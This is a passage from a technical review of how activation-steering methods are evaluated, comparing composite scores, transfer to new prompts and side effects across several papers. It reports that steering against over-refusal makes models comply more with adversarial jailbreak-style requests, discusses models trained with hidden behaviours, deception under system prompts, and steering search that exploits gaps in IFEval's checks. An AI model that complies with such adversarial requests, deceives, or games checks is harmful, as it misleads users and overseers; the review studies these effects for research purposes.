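AlignX gains 0.7 percentage points in win rate over TrinityX, but its truthful-informative rate is lower. With both training stages complete, TrinityX is ahead on both measures on the same model, with a win rate of 96.75 against 91.15 and a truthful-informative rate of 98.66 against 91.10. AlignX has slightly fewer unsafe replies, 29.35% against 30.03%. Kashyap and colleagues also claim a 69.43% improvement in the average over both earlier systems, but that figure is correct only for H3Fusion, since TrinityX's average is higher than the AlignX average they compare it with. Percentage changes in this average are a poor guide anyway, because the average can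 be negative, as it is for H3Fusion in the table above (−3.13).

### The held-out test on HoneSet

Both papers also report results on HoneSet, a benchmark that was not used in training. It has 930 questions in six categories and tests whether a model stays honest while trying to help. These results are the most direct evidence on benchmark optimisation, but they are limited.

The AlignX paper reports HoneSet results only for four base models trained with AlignX. Without results for the untrained models, TrinityX or H3Fusion, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement, if any, carried over to new questions. For example, the average of 47.15 on LLaMA-2-7B might be a large or small gain over the untrained model.

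One of the four rows also looks like an error. For DeepSeek-7B on HoneSet, Kashyap and colleagues list a win rate of 92.10, an unsafe rate of 27.95, a truthful-informative rate of 93.25 and an average of 52.47. Their text gives the same four figures for DeepSeek-7B on the main benchmarks, though the main results table has a win rate of 97.10 and an average of 54.13, with the other two figures unchanged. Two different sets of questions are very unlikely to produce the same results to two decimal places, so somebody probably copied the numbers from one place to the other. The claim that DeepSeek-7B does best on HoneSet depends on this row, so it should be disregarded until the researchers explain the match.

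The TrinityX paper is more informative here. It has no outside baselines either, but it does give results for the base model and for each stage of training, so readers can work out retention. For LLaMA-2-7B:

| Measure | Main benchmarks, base → full | HoneSet, base → full | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 36.75 → 96.75 | 34.12 → 74.62 | 0.68 |
| Truthful-informative | 40.66 → 98.66 | 36.75 → 66.08 | 0.51 |
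| Unsafe (lower is better) | 41.03 → 30.03 | 44.20 → 10.55 | 3.06 |
| Average | 12.12 → 55.12 | 8.89 → 43.38 | 0.80 |

TrinityX kept 80% of its gain in average score on new questions, but only half of its gain in truthful and informative answers on HoneSet, a benchmark about honesty. The average stayed high because the unsafe rate fell three times as far as it had on the main benchmarks. That could mean that the training made the model safer in general, or that HoneSet's questions gave the trained model less opportunity to say something harmful. Any retention ratio computed from a composite score can hide a loss in this way.

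On HoneSet with LLaMA-2-7B, AlignX averages 47.15 and TrinityX 43.38, a comparison that neither of the two papers makes. AlignX therefore appears to generalise better, but 30.89% of its replies are unsafe, compared with 10.55% for TrinityX.

### Averages over unlike cases

Even a score that measures only one thing becomes a composite when researchers average it over different kinds of cases. For example, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered a model towards each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy and had GPT-4o and Claude judge which level the feedback had reached. The unsteered model strongly favours "Evaluate". A method that produced "Evaluate" feedback for every target would average 16.7%, scoring 100% on that level and 0% on the other five.

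One variant of their method, which penalizes moving too far from the original activations, comes close to doing this. With GPT-4o as the judge, it reached the target 80.2% of the time for "Evaluate", 16.3% for "Analyze" and less than 5% for each of the other four levels. It had almost no control over the level, but its average of 18.3% makes it look like a modest improvement on three of the baselines, which averaged between 16.0% and 17.1%. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas published all six rates and pointed out the collapse themselves. Their preferred version averaged 25.4% and did better on the levels that the model does not produce by default, though it still reached "Apply" only 8.4% of the time.

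In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) report the same weakness in ordinary benchmarks, based on 36 models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped each benchmark's questions by how similar a model's predictions on them were, then measured how well overall accuracy represented accuracy in each group. To test this, they removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy remained fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, often by a statistically significant amount. Part of a model's PubMedQA score therefore depends on which kinds of question are most common in the benchmark.

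Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting a measure they call HARMONY beside the overall accuracy. It gives each of the k groups a weight:

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) ÷ b)²)

Here wᵢ is the group's share of the questions, aᵢ is its accuracy and μ is the overall accuracy. The weight shrinks as a group's accuracy moves away from the overall figure, and b controls how fast. After rescaling the weights to add up to one, they compute:

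HARMONY = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) ÷ log k

The result is 1 when the weights are equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. A low value is a sign that a few groups dominate the score or that some groups differ greatly from the rest.

A high HARMONY score can hide large differences between groups, because b grows with the typical spread of the accuracies. Three equally sized groups at 90%, 60% and 30% score 0.98, barely below the 0.99 for groups at 61%, 60% and 59%. HARMONY can detect one group that stands apart from others that agree, as when four equally sized groups at 80%, 80%, 80% and 20% score 0.79. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present it as a complement to the results for each group, and they warn that it depends on how the grouping is done. For a steering study with six targets, printing all six results is easier and more informative.

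### What to publish beside a single number

Composite scores are hard to do without for tuning and ranking. A researcher choosing between 14 steering factors needs a single score to maximise, and maximising the concept grade alone would favour factors that ruin the text. When one method is stronger on relevance and another on the target concept, ranking them requires weighting the two, and a formula at least makes the weighting public. Fixing the formula in advance also prevents researchers from emphasising whichever measure happened to improve. None of this is a reason to report a composite without its component scores.

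The parts of a composite score can change the meaning of a result. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trains a small add-on that can push a model towards honesty or dishonesty, using 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. Clark tests it on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. A new composite score, Steering F1, rewards changes of answer in the intended direction and penalises changes in the wrong direction. It also penalises changed answers to control questions, such as sums or a favourite colour, which honesty should not affect. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scores 31.2, against 4.5 for a simple prompt and 13.0 for a prompt written by a language model.

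Clark also publishes the rates behind the score. AntiPaSTO changed 29.9% of the answers about honesty and 47.0% of the control answers, while the simple prompt changed 10.0% and 13.4%. Both interventions changed control answers more often than honesty answers, so AntiPaSTO's nearly sevenfold lead reflects a stronger effect on the model, not a more precise one. The result is poor evidence that the effect is confined to honesty, but it is still decent evidence that the effect carries over to new prompts, because Clark chose a test very unlike the training data.

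When a paper reports the component scores, readers can also check the composite. In one AlignX experiment, Kashyap and colleagues remove the mixture of components and test the remaining system with and without two calibration steps. The average they report falls from 39.10 to 37.43 with calibration, but applying their formula to the three measures in the same rows gives a rise from 37.77 to 39.43.

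When a composite is built from grades of individual answers, it needs to be reported with more than the average of each component, because averages don't show whether the same answers do well on every component. In the AxBench example, the share of responses with no grade of zero distinguishes the two methods, at 50% for the erratic one and 100% for the mediocre one. On TruthfulQA, the equivalent is the share of answers that are truthful but uninformative.

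Another remedy is to set minimum levels, so that high scores elsewhere can't offset a serious failure. If the AlignX comparison admitted only systems with at most 5% unsafe output, the full versions of both AlignX and TrinityX would drop out, since all of them exceed 27%. The TrinityX variant with 2.13% would come first. Methods with no reported unsafe rate would not qualify, which is fairer than treating the rate as zero. However, a 5% limit would accept a system at 4.9% and reject one at 5.1% despite the tiny difference, and researchers who set the limit after seeing the results could choose one that makes a particular system win.

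Plotting the trade-off avoids choosing either a limit or a weight. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas raise the steering strength step by step and plot both task success and the distortion of the model's next-token probabilities, so a reader can see where further gains in task success no longer justify the added distortion. Dalili and colleagues build their steering from TruthfulQA and plot each method's score there against its accuracy on other tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Several methods that score well on TruthfulQA lose a good deal of accuracy on the other tests.

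In the same paper, Dalili and colleagues add a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike those used to build it, and apply it to four steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The gate lowers TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points, so it would look harmful on that benchmark alone, but it brings mathematics and general-knowledge accuracy back close to the level of the unsteered model. The paper's plots don't show changes in informativeness separately, because their TruthfulQA axis is the combined score. On the same model, COBRAS without the gate raises that score from 43.0 to 68.1 while the share of informative answers falls from 97.6% to 84.9%.

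## Experiments that keep the behaviour and change the prompts

Scoring the target effect and the side effects separately shows what a method does on one set of prompts. To test whether it does the same on others, researchers keep the target behaviour and change the prompts. They may add a sentence to every question, write new questions, or disguise requests that the model should refuse. Published results differ on how well steering carries over to new prompts, partly because these changes vary so much in size and partly because researchers measure success differently.

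### Steerability under four changes of prompt

In 2024, Tan and colleagues ran the experiment that later studies of this question build on. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most about a model's supposed opinions, personality or goals, such as religious belief, narcissism or a wish to avoid shutdown. For each set, they built one difference-of-means vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat and another for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

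Their measure, steerability, uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. For each question, they compute:

propensity = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

They repeat this at seven steering factors from −1.5 to 1.5, average over the questions at each factor and fit a straight line through the seven averages. Steerability is the slope of that line. If the average propensity rises from −1 at a factor of −1 to 0.5 at zero and 2 at a factor of 1, the steerability is 1.5. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect, and a negative slope means it shifts the propensity in the opposite direction to the one intended.

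The slope measures how far the model's preference moves, not how many of its answers change. If the model is evenly split between two answers, raising the propensity by 1 takes the probability of the target answer from 50% to 73%. If the propensity starts at −4, the same rise takes the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, so the model still gives the other answer about 95% of the time.

To change the prompts, Tan and colleagues add a sentence that encourages or discourages the behaviour. For the belief that no humans are watching, the encouraging sentence is "You believe you are not being watched by humans." The sentence goes either into the user's message or into the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and comes before anything the user writes. They test four combinations:

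| Prompts used to build the vector | Prompts used to test it |
|---|---|
| Neutral | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Neutral | User message discourages it |
| System prompt encourages it | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages it | User message encourages it |

Vectors built from different prompts can differ in length, and a longer vector has more effect when multiplied by the same factor. Tan and colleagues therefore rescale every vector for a behaviour to the length of the vector built from neutral prompts.

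Steerability under the new prompts followed steerability under the neutral ones fairly closely. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that both conditions put the behaviours in exactly the same order. Someone choosing which vectors to deploy can therefore expect that a vector that works well on neutral prompts will probably still be among the better ones when users add their own instructions. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect remains. If the new prompts halved the steerability of every behaviour, the correlation would still be 1. Tan and colleagues report that steerability was lower on average under the new prompts, especially for Qwen, and that the vectors for several behaviours transferred badly.

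Less of the steering effect transferred when the unsteered model's propensity for the behaviour differed more between the two kinds of prompt, though the relation was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues see this as a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

The choice of behaviour mattered more than the choice of model. The behaviours ranked in a similar order on both models, with a correlation of 0.769 on the neutral prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. Steering hardly affected many behaviours even on neutral prompts. For those behaviours, a low score on new prompts is not evidence of benchmark optimisation, because steering had little effect to begin with.

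### Questions that move the wrong way

Steerability is an average over questions, so it can look good even when the vector fails on many of them. A slope of 0.5 could mean 0.5 on every question, or 2 on half of them and −1 on the rest. Tan and colleagues therefore also fitted a line for each question separately. Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, and for several behaviours the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. These were held-out questions with neutral prompts, so the failures occur even in-domain.

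The answer format explains some of this, even though Tan and colleagues shuffled the option letters when building their vectors. They split the test questions by which letter stood for the behaviour. Many vectors had different steerability in the two groups, which would not happen if they affected only the behaviour. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the behaviour was option B, while one for self-awareness worked better when it was option A. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes".

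A stricter test would ask each question twice, with the options swapped. Suppose that each unit of the steering factor adds b to the propensity through the behaviour itself and p to the logit of "A" relative to "B", regardless of the options' content. The slope is then b + p when the behaviour is option A and b − p when it is option B. If the two slopes are 1.6 and −0.4, b is 0.6 and p is 1.0. A benchmark that always put the behaviour under "A" would give a steerability of 1.6, 1.0 of which comes from the letter. A balanced benchmark would give the correct average of 0.6, but the vector would still steer away from the behaviour on the half of the questions where it is option B. Tan and colleagues compared two groups of different questions instead of swapping the options within each one, so their split can reveal a letter bias on average but can't separate it from the target effect on a single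 question.

This bias is harder to remove than the ordinary position bias of language models. A fixed preference for "A" raises the propensity by the same amount at every steering factor, so it does not change the slope, and researchers can correct for it. The bias here changes the slope, and shuffling the letters did not prevent it. The letter and the Yes/No wording account for a large part of the variation between questions for some behaviours, but most of the variation remains unexplained for others.

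### New questions instead of an added sentence

Adding a sentence to a question is a fairly mild change, since the question, the two options and the answer format stay the same. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) changed all three in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They built vectors for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models from the same collection of two-option questions that Tan and colleagues used, then created 540 new questions covering nine behaviours, including the main personality traits, political bias and power-seeking. Half describe a choice in ordinary language, and half are open-ended. One asks whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team.

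On held-out questions from the original collection, the vectors raised the share of answers showing the behaviour at factors between 0 and 2 for the smaller model and between 0 and 6 for the larger one. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. On the new questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded each answer for behaviour and coherence, and Hao and colleagues multiplied the two grades. They found no clear effect in either steered model, although they allow that a slight upward slope between factors of −2 and 2 may be a faint signal. They conclude that this kind of steering is reliable only in-distribution, meaning here on text like that used to build the vector.

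Transfer also failed in the other direction. Hao and colleagues built a second set of vectors, each from a single pair of sentences describing the behaviour and its opposite. These did poorly on the two-option questions, with some improvement in the larger model. The change of source isn't the only reason, because a vector from one pair is noisier than a vector from hundreds. With vectors built from the questions themselves, performance levelled off at about 80 to 100 examples.

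Tan and colleagues find that steering mostly generalises, while Hao and colleagues find that it doesn't, but this apparent disagreement is partly due to different measures. A slope in logits captures any shift in the model's preference, even when the chosen answer stays the same, whereas a judge can grade only the text that the model produced. Multiplying the behaviour grade by coherence can also hide an effect. If steering raises the grade from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers coherence from 1 to 0.8, the product stays at 0.4. The papers also summarise their results differently. Tan and colleagues correlate results across many behaviours, which barely reflects a general weakening of the effect. Hao and colleagues average over nine behaviours, so the failures could hide a few good transfers.

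The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the whole loss, though. Hao and colleagues' in-domain test counted the answers the model chose, a coarser measure than logits, and the effect was still clear. But they changed the measure along with the questions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss came from each. Counting the model's choices on the new two-option questions would help separate them, because those questions still have one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.

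The results are compatible if the effect of steering depends on how much the prompt changes. Many vectors built from two-option questions still work when someone adds a sentence to the prompt, but lose most of their visible effect when the model has to answer an ordinary question in its own words. Success on two-option questions would then be poor evidence that a vector can control a chatbot, because people seldom ask a chatbot to pick a letter.

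### One steering factor for every test

Hao and colleagues plotted results over a range of factors, but anyone deploying a steered model must choose one before seeing the prompts. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *FaithSteer-BENCH*, around this constraint. For each model and method, they chose one factor using separate calibration questions and kept it for every later test.

Choosing a new factor for each test would make the comparison misleading. Suppose a factor of 1 scores 0.80 on ordinary prompts and 0.50 on altered ones, while a factor of 3 scores 0.60 and 0.75. A researcher who retuned would report 0.80 and 0.75, so the method would seem to keep 94% of its score, even though neither factor does well on both kinds of prompt. Retuning also brings back the inflation that comes from keeping the best of several noisy results.

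Each method then faces three gates, with thresholds that Ding and colleagues set in advance on separate development data:

| Gate | What a method needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Control | Average probability of the target answer at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy at least 0.05 above it; variance of the gain across questions at most 0.020 |
| Capability | Average accuracy on four unrelated tests no more than 0.02 below the unsteered model |
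| Robustness | In the worst stress test, at least 80% of the target answer's probability on ordinary prompts |

The stress tests keep the target behaviour but change the context. Some give the model a role or tell it to take a stance. Others replace the option letters with numbers, translate the question, or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of characters that looks unreadable. Ding and colleagues also rebuild the steering vectors from a fraction of the data.

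Their summary covers the refusal questions, with two methods, the difference of means and a linear probe, on four models. None of the eight combinations passes the control gate, and one passes the robustness gate. Only the difference of means passes the capability gate, on all four models, although the linear probe controls refusal at least about as well. In AxBench, by contrast, the linear probe steered far worse than the difference of means.

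Steering raised the probability of the target answer in all eight combinations, so failing the control gate doesn't mean it had no effect. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the difference of means raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77. The final level was high enough, but the gain was less than the required 0.15. In Gemma-7B, the same method raised it from 0.42 to 0.58, which was a large enough gain but left the final level too low. The limit on variance is also demanding. A variance of 0.020 means that gains on individual questions typically differ from the average by about 14 percentage points, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat they differed by about 22 points.

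The failures on capability are partly due to Ding and colleagues choosing the factor that maximises control alone. For the linear probe, that factor was 20 on three of the four models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered average accuracy on the unrelated tests by 11 points, while the difference of means raised it by 1.5. The probe might have passed with a smaller factor. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single factor can't show the whole trade-off between control and capability.

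The robustness results need a closer look. These are the probabilities of the target answer for refusal, using the difference of means:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | With a role prompt | Numbers for letters | Base64 | Worst retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
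| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Retention in this benchmark is the probability under stress divided by the probability on ordinary prompts, not the share of the gain that survives. Gemma-7B gets the only pass because its probability on ordinary prompts was already low, at 0.58. Its 0.48 under stress is 83% of that, but it is also about what a model would score by guessing between two options.

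Encoding the questions in Base64 brings every model's score to about 0.5, whatever it was before. The same happens with the linear probe, and with both methods on a second set of questions about hallucination, where all the Base64 results lie between 0.46 and 0.51. The most likely explanation is that these fairly small models can't read the encoded questions. Even a model steered strongly towards refusing still has to identify which letter stands for refusing. Ding and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. When they steered Llama-2-13B-Chat with the linear probe on encoded questions, the vector moved the activations slightly further than usual and in a more consistent direction, yet the probability of the target answer fell to 0.49. They take this as a sign that a consistent internal shift doesn't guarantee control. It could equally mean that the steering worked but the model couldn't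 read the options.

If Base64 always reduces performance to guessing, no method can pass both the control gate and the robustness gate. The control gate requires a probability of at least 0.70. Guessing gives 0.50, which is at most 71% of a passing control probability, and the robustness gate requires 80%. Running the unsteered model on encoded questions with known answers would show whether it can read Base64.

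The other stress tests are more informative because the models can read the prompts. Replacing letters with numbers changed the refusal results by at most 0.05, so the vectors don't depend heavily on the labels "A" and "B". This doesn't rule out position bias, since the order of the options stayed the same. Vectors built from a tenth of the data did about as well as the full ones, in line with Hao and colleagues' finding that extra examples soon stop helping. Telling the model to take a fixed stance hurt the results more. With the difference of means, the probability of the target answer fell from 0.77 to 0.63 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.66 to 0.55 in Qwen, though it stayed at 0.75 in Llama-2-13B-Chat.

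Even these drops are ambiguous, because the tables for the role, stance and label tests list only steered models. An instruction that lowers the probability by 0.14 might lower it just as much without steering, which would mean the vector's own effect was unchanged. Likewise, the role prompt that raises it from 0.75 to 0.86 might do the same without steering. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a slope across steering factors under the same prompt. Small differences in the table may also be noise. The refusal accuracies on ordinary prompts are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests a test set of only 50 questions.

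### When the effect carries over too far

A steering effect that carries over to new prompts can be undesirable. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steer against over-refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless request, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer such questions might also make it more willing to answer dangerous ones.

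They call the size of the intended change efficacy and the absence of other changes specificity. They divide specificity into three kinds and test each on over-refusal and on models' tendency to ignore the text they are given and answer from memory.

| Specificity | Steering against over-refusal | Steering towards the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency, general knowledge and maths stay the same | The same |
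| Control | The model still refuses plainly harmful requests | It still answers correctly from memory when there is no text |
| Robust | It still refuses when adversarial text comes with the request | It still answers correctly when the text is on a related topic but irrelevant |

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose each factor for the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They also included refusals of harmful requests among the examples the model should imitate, or, for the method called partial orthogonalisation, removed from the vector the direction associated with justified refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

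| Method | Answers harmless requests, original dataset | Answers harmless requests, second dataset | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety with adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
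| Partial orthogonalisation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

The target effect carries over to the second dataset, ORBench, for four of the five methods. Some gains are larger on ORBench because the model refused more of its requests to begin with. The exception, the supervised steering vector, helped a little on the original dataset but made the model refuse far more on ORBench, which an in-domain test would have missed. The compliance measure is lenient because it counts any response without a typical refusal phrase as compliant. The perfect score for partial orthogonalisation therefore means that the model never refused, but not that every answer was useful.

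Safety on plainly harmful requests dropped significantly only for the linear probe. With adversarial text, written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, one model's safety score fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, a relative fall of 35% to 55% depending on the method. The other models lost between 5 and 18 percentage points. General abilities were largely unaffected, so an evaluation limited to efficacy, fluency, general knowledge and refusals of plainly harmful requests could have found most of these methods safe.

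The difference between the two safety columns follows from how Goyal and Daumé tuned the methods. They built the vectors and chose the steering factor using plainly harmful requests from the same dataset, so the test on such requests is in-domain. The adversarial prompts appeared only in the final test. Leaving refusals out of the training examples did little to change how much robustness fell.

Goyal and Daumé also looked at the activations. Adversarial text moved harmful requests towards the region where harmless ones lie, so a vector that promotes compliance there affects both. A toy example shows why the plain requests hid the problem. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and steering lowers the score by 1. A plainly harmful request at 5 drops to 4, and the model still refuses. A harmless request at 0.5 drops to −0.5, so the model answers it, as intended.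 A disguised harmful request at 0.5 also drops to −0.5, so the model answers it too. The actual evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations that have thousands of dimensions, so this account is plausible but not established.

Steering towards the supplied text produced the same pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of answers that followed the text by 17 to 22 percentage points and hardly affected answers from memory. When the text was on topic but irrelevant, for example about the 1996 basketball championship when the question was about 1994, accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. With one method on Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 0.25 to 0.01. In both experiments the vector generalised to prompts where the effect was unwanted, which a test of efficacy on new data would count as a success.

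The experiments compare steered models with unsteered ones but include no prompt or fine-tuned model that reduces over-refusal by the same amount. They therefore can't show that steering is riskier than prompting or fine-tuning as a way to make a model more compliant. Goyal and Daumé suggest that tuning on adversarial prompts might help, but warn that the protection may not extend to new attacks. Such tuning would also bring those prompts in-domain, so a fair test would need attacks of a different kind.

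### An honesty vector that transfers

Some steering carries over to very different tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty when the system prompt tells them to deceive. They build the vector from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes an answer under each prompt. The researchers then train a linear probe on activations averaged over each whole answer and take the steering vector's direction from the probe.

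Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token, whereas two of their three methods leave some tokens unchanged. Suppose the probe's boundary between dishonest and honest activations lies at 0 along this direction, and honest answers average 2. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves a token at −1 up to a target such as 2 and leaves a token at 1 unchanged because it is already on the honest side. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the token at −1 to 1, so a token just below the boundary moves only slightly. Both methods preserved general capabilities better than adding a fixed vector, although Llama still lost some capability when Steer-to-Target-Projection steered it towards honesty.

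Herbster and colleagues then tested the honesty direction in four settings unlike the scenarios used to derive it. They report that steering significantly raised scores on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, and reduced deception in the multi-agent game Among Us. On AuditBench, which uses models trained to have hidden behaviours, steering doubled the rate at which auditing uncovered those behaviours. It also restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data and had not been prompted to deceive.

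These results count against a general rule that contrastive steering works only in-distribution. Model size alone can't explain the contrast with Hao and colleagues, who also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The source of the vector may matter more. Hao and colleagues took their main vectors from the point where a model picks "A" or "B", while Herbster and colleagues averaged over complete answers. Complete answers are much closer to the text the model must produce in the new tests. Herbster and colleagues also studied one trait in depth, while Hao and colleagues averaged over nine. Building an honesty vector from each kind of data for the same model, then testing both on MASK, would show how much the source matters.

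An intervention can also raise honesty scores without having a specific effect. Deception is part of the rules of Among Us, so a model that stops deceiving there has become honest even where the task calls for deception. On AuditBench, a model that confessed to everything would also reveal its hidden behaviours, so the discovery rate should be reported with the rate of false confessions.

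## Steering tested on instruction-following benchmarks

A team can build a steering method to raise a model's IFEval score, or build it for another purpose and then use IFEval to check whether the model still follows instructions. When IFEval is the target, a higher score may come from fitting its 25 constraint types or its checking program. This is less of a worry when IFEval is only a check, because nobody has tuned the method to do well on it, but a steady score then rules out only the kinds of damage that IFEval can detect.

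### Vectors built for IFEval's own constraints

Stolfo and colleagues tested steering on IFEval in 2024, and later papers still use their set-up as a reference. Their format test has 163 IFEval prompts. To create data for the steering vectors, they had GPT-4o strip the constraints from IFEval's prompts and then add each format constraint in turn to the resulting queries. This gave about 450 prompts per constraint. They removed every pairing of query and constraint that also occurs in the test. For example, if a test prompt asks for a comma-free summary of a Wikipedia page, the data for the no-comma vector excludes that summary request, but the data for the lowercase vector may well include it.

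The filter stops a vector from encoding anything about its own test questions, but the test is still in-domain because it uses the same constraint types and pool of queries. GPT-4o also based the wording of the added constraints on examples from IFEval. Stolfo and colleagues used IFEval's checking program to help choose the layer. For each constraint and model, they tried several layers on eight validation prompts, kept the most accurate one and switched steering off if no layer helped. Switching it off in those cases makes the average look better. For example, one constraint demands a fixed reply such as "My answer is yes", and no layer improved it on any of the four models, so its "steered" result is the unsteered one.

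The exact accuracies appear in a later paper by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), *Steer Like the LLM*, next to baselines for the same models (in per cent):

| | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Steering only | 30.1 | 30.1 | 14.1 | 28.9 |
| Instruction only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and steering | 78.6 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 86.6 |

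A model that has received no instruction still passes about one in ten checks by accident, for instance by answering a short question without a comma. Steering alone closes 13% to 35% of the gap between that baseline and the score with a written instruction. The vectors therefore carry information about the constraints, since the prompts in that condition contain none, but they work much less well than written instructions. Adding steering to a written instruction raises the score by 6.1 points for Phi-3, 9.3 for Gemma-2-2B, and less than 2 for the other two models.

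Small differences between papers' results mean little here. When Heyman and Vandeputte ran the published code, steering alone reached 39.1% on Gemma-2-2B instead of 30.1%. That nine-point difference between two runs of nominally the same method is about as large as the biggest gain from adding steering to an instruction.

Stolfo and colleagues also report benchmark optimisation in their own results, where gaps in IFEval's checks sometimes led their search to pick settings that steer too hard. The check for sections, for example, tests for the section markers but not for any content in the sections. One reply, steered towards capital letters, repeated near-identical numbered sentences about a film villain's redemption. It met the constraint, but its quality score from GPT-4o fell from 1 to 0.4. Such failures were rare, and the average loss of quality was about the same as that from writing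 the instruction into the prompt.

Stolfo and colleagues' experiment on length tests steering further from the data used to build the vector. They built one vector from general requests such as "Be concise", using 50 queries, and tested it on 200 other queries with limits of one to five sentences. Compliance improved at all five limits, although the requests used to build the vector contained no numbers. An upper limit is a lenient test, because anything that shortens the reply helps to meet it. They also report positive results for exact lengths, where a reply can fail by being too short.

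Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely to appear. The contrast between prompts with and without "do not mention step" evidently captured "step" better than it captured "do not". Stolfo and colleagues got around this by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A vector may therefore not have the effect that the prompts used to build it suggest.

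### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte ask why written instructions work so much better than steering vectors. They take a response that a model wrote under a steering prompt and run it through the model twice, with and without that prompt. Subtracting the activations shows what the prompt changes at each token. The change is large at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries and points where the answer could turn towards or away from the behaviour, and close to zero at others.

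Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a separate strength for each token:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The method learns v, w and b during training. If w·h + b is 2 for a token at the start of a sentence and −1 for a token in the middle of a word, the method adds 2αv at the first token and nothing at the second. One version of PSR learns to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes. Another learns to make the prompted response likely, without having to match those activations. Both train only on responses where the prompt worked, so PSR can in principle do better than the prompt it imitates.

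Heyman and Vandeputte ran PSR on three benchmarks. The first tests three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate), with the strength adjusted until the text is as coherent as it is under prompting. They chose the method's other settings on two different traits, apathy and humour. On IFEval they fixed α at 1 and left the instruction out of the prompt. On AxBench they followed the standard procedure. These are the scores for PSR applied at every layer:

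| Benchmark and model | Prompting | PSR trained on activations | PSR trained on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 94.4 |
| Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 82.3 |
| Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 65.7 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.871 | 0.690 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 1.120 | 0.827 |
| IFEval, Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| IFEval, Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 61.2 | 68.7 |
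| IFEval, Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 |

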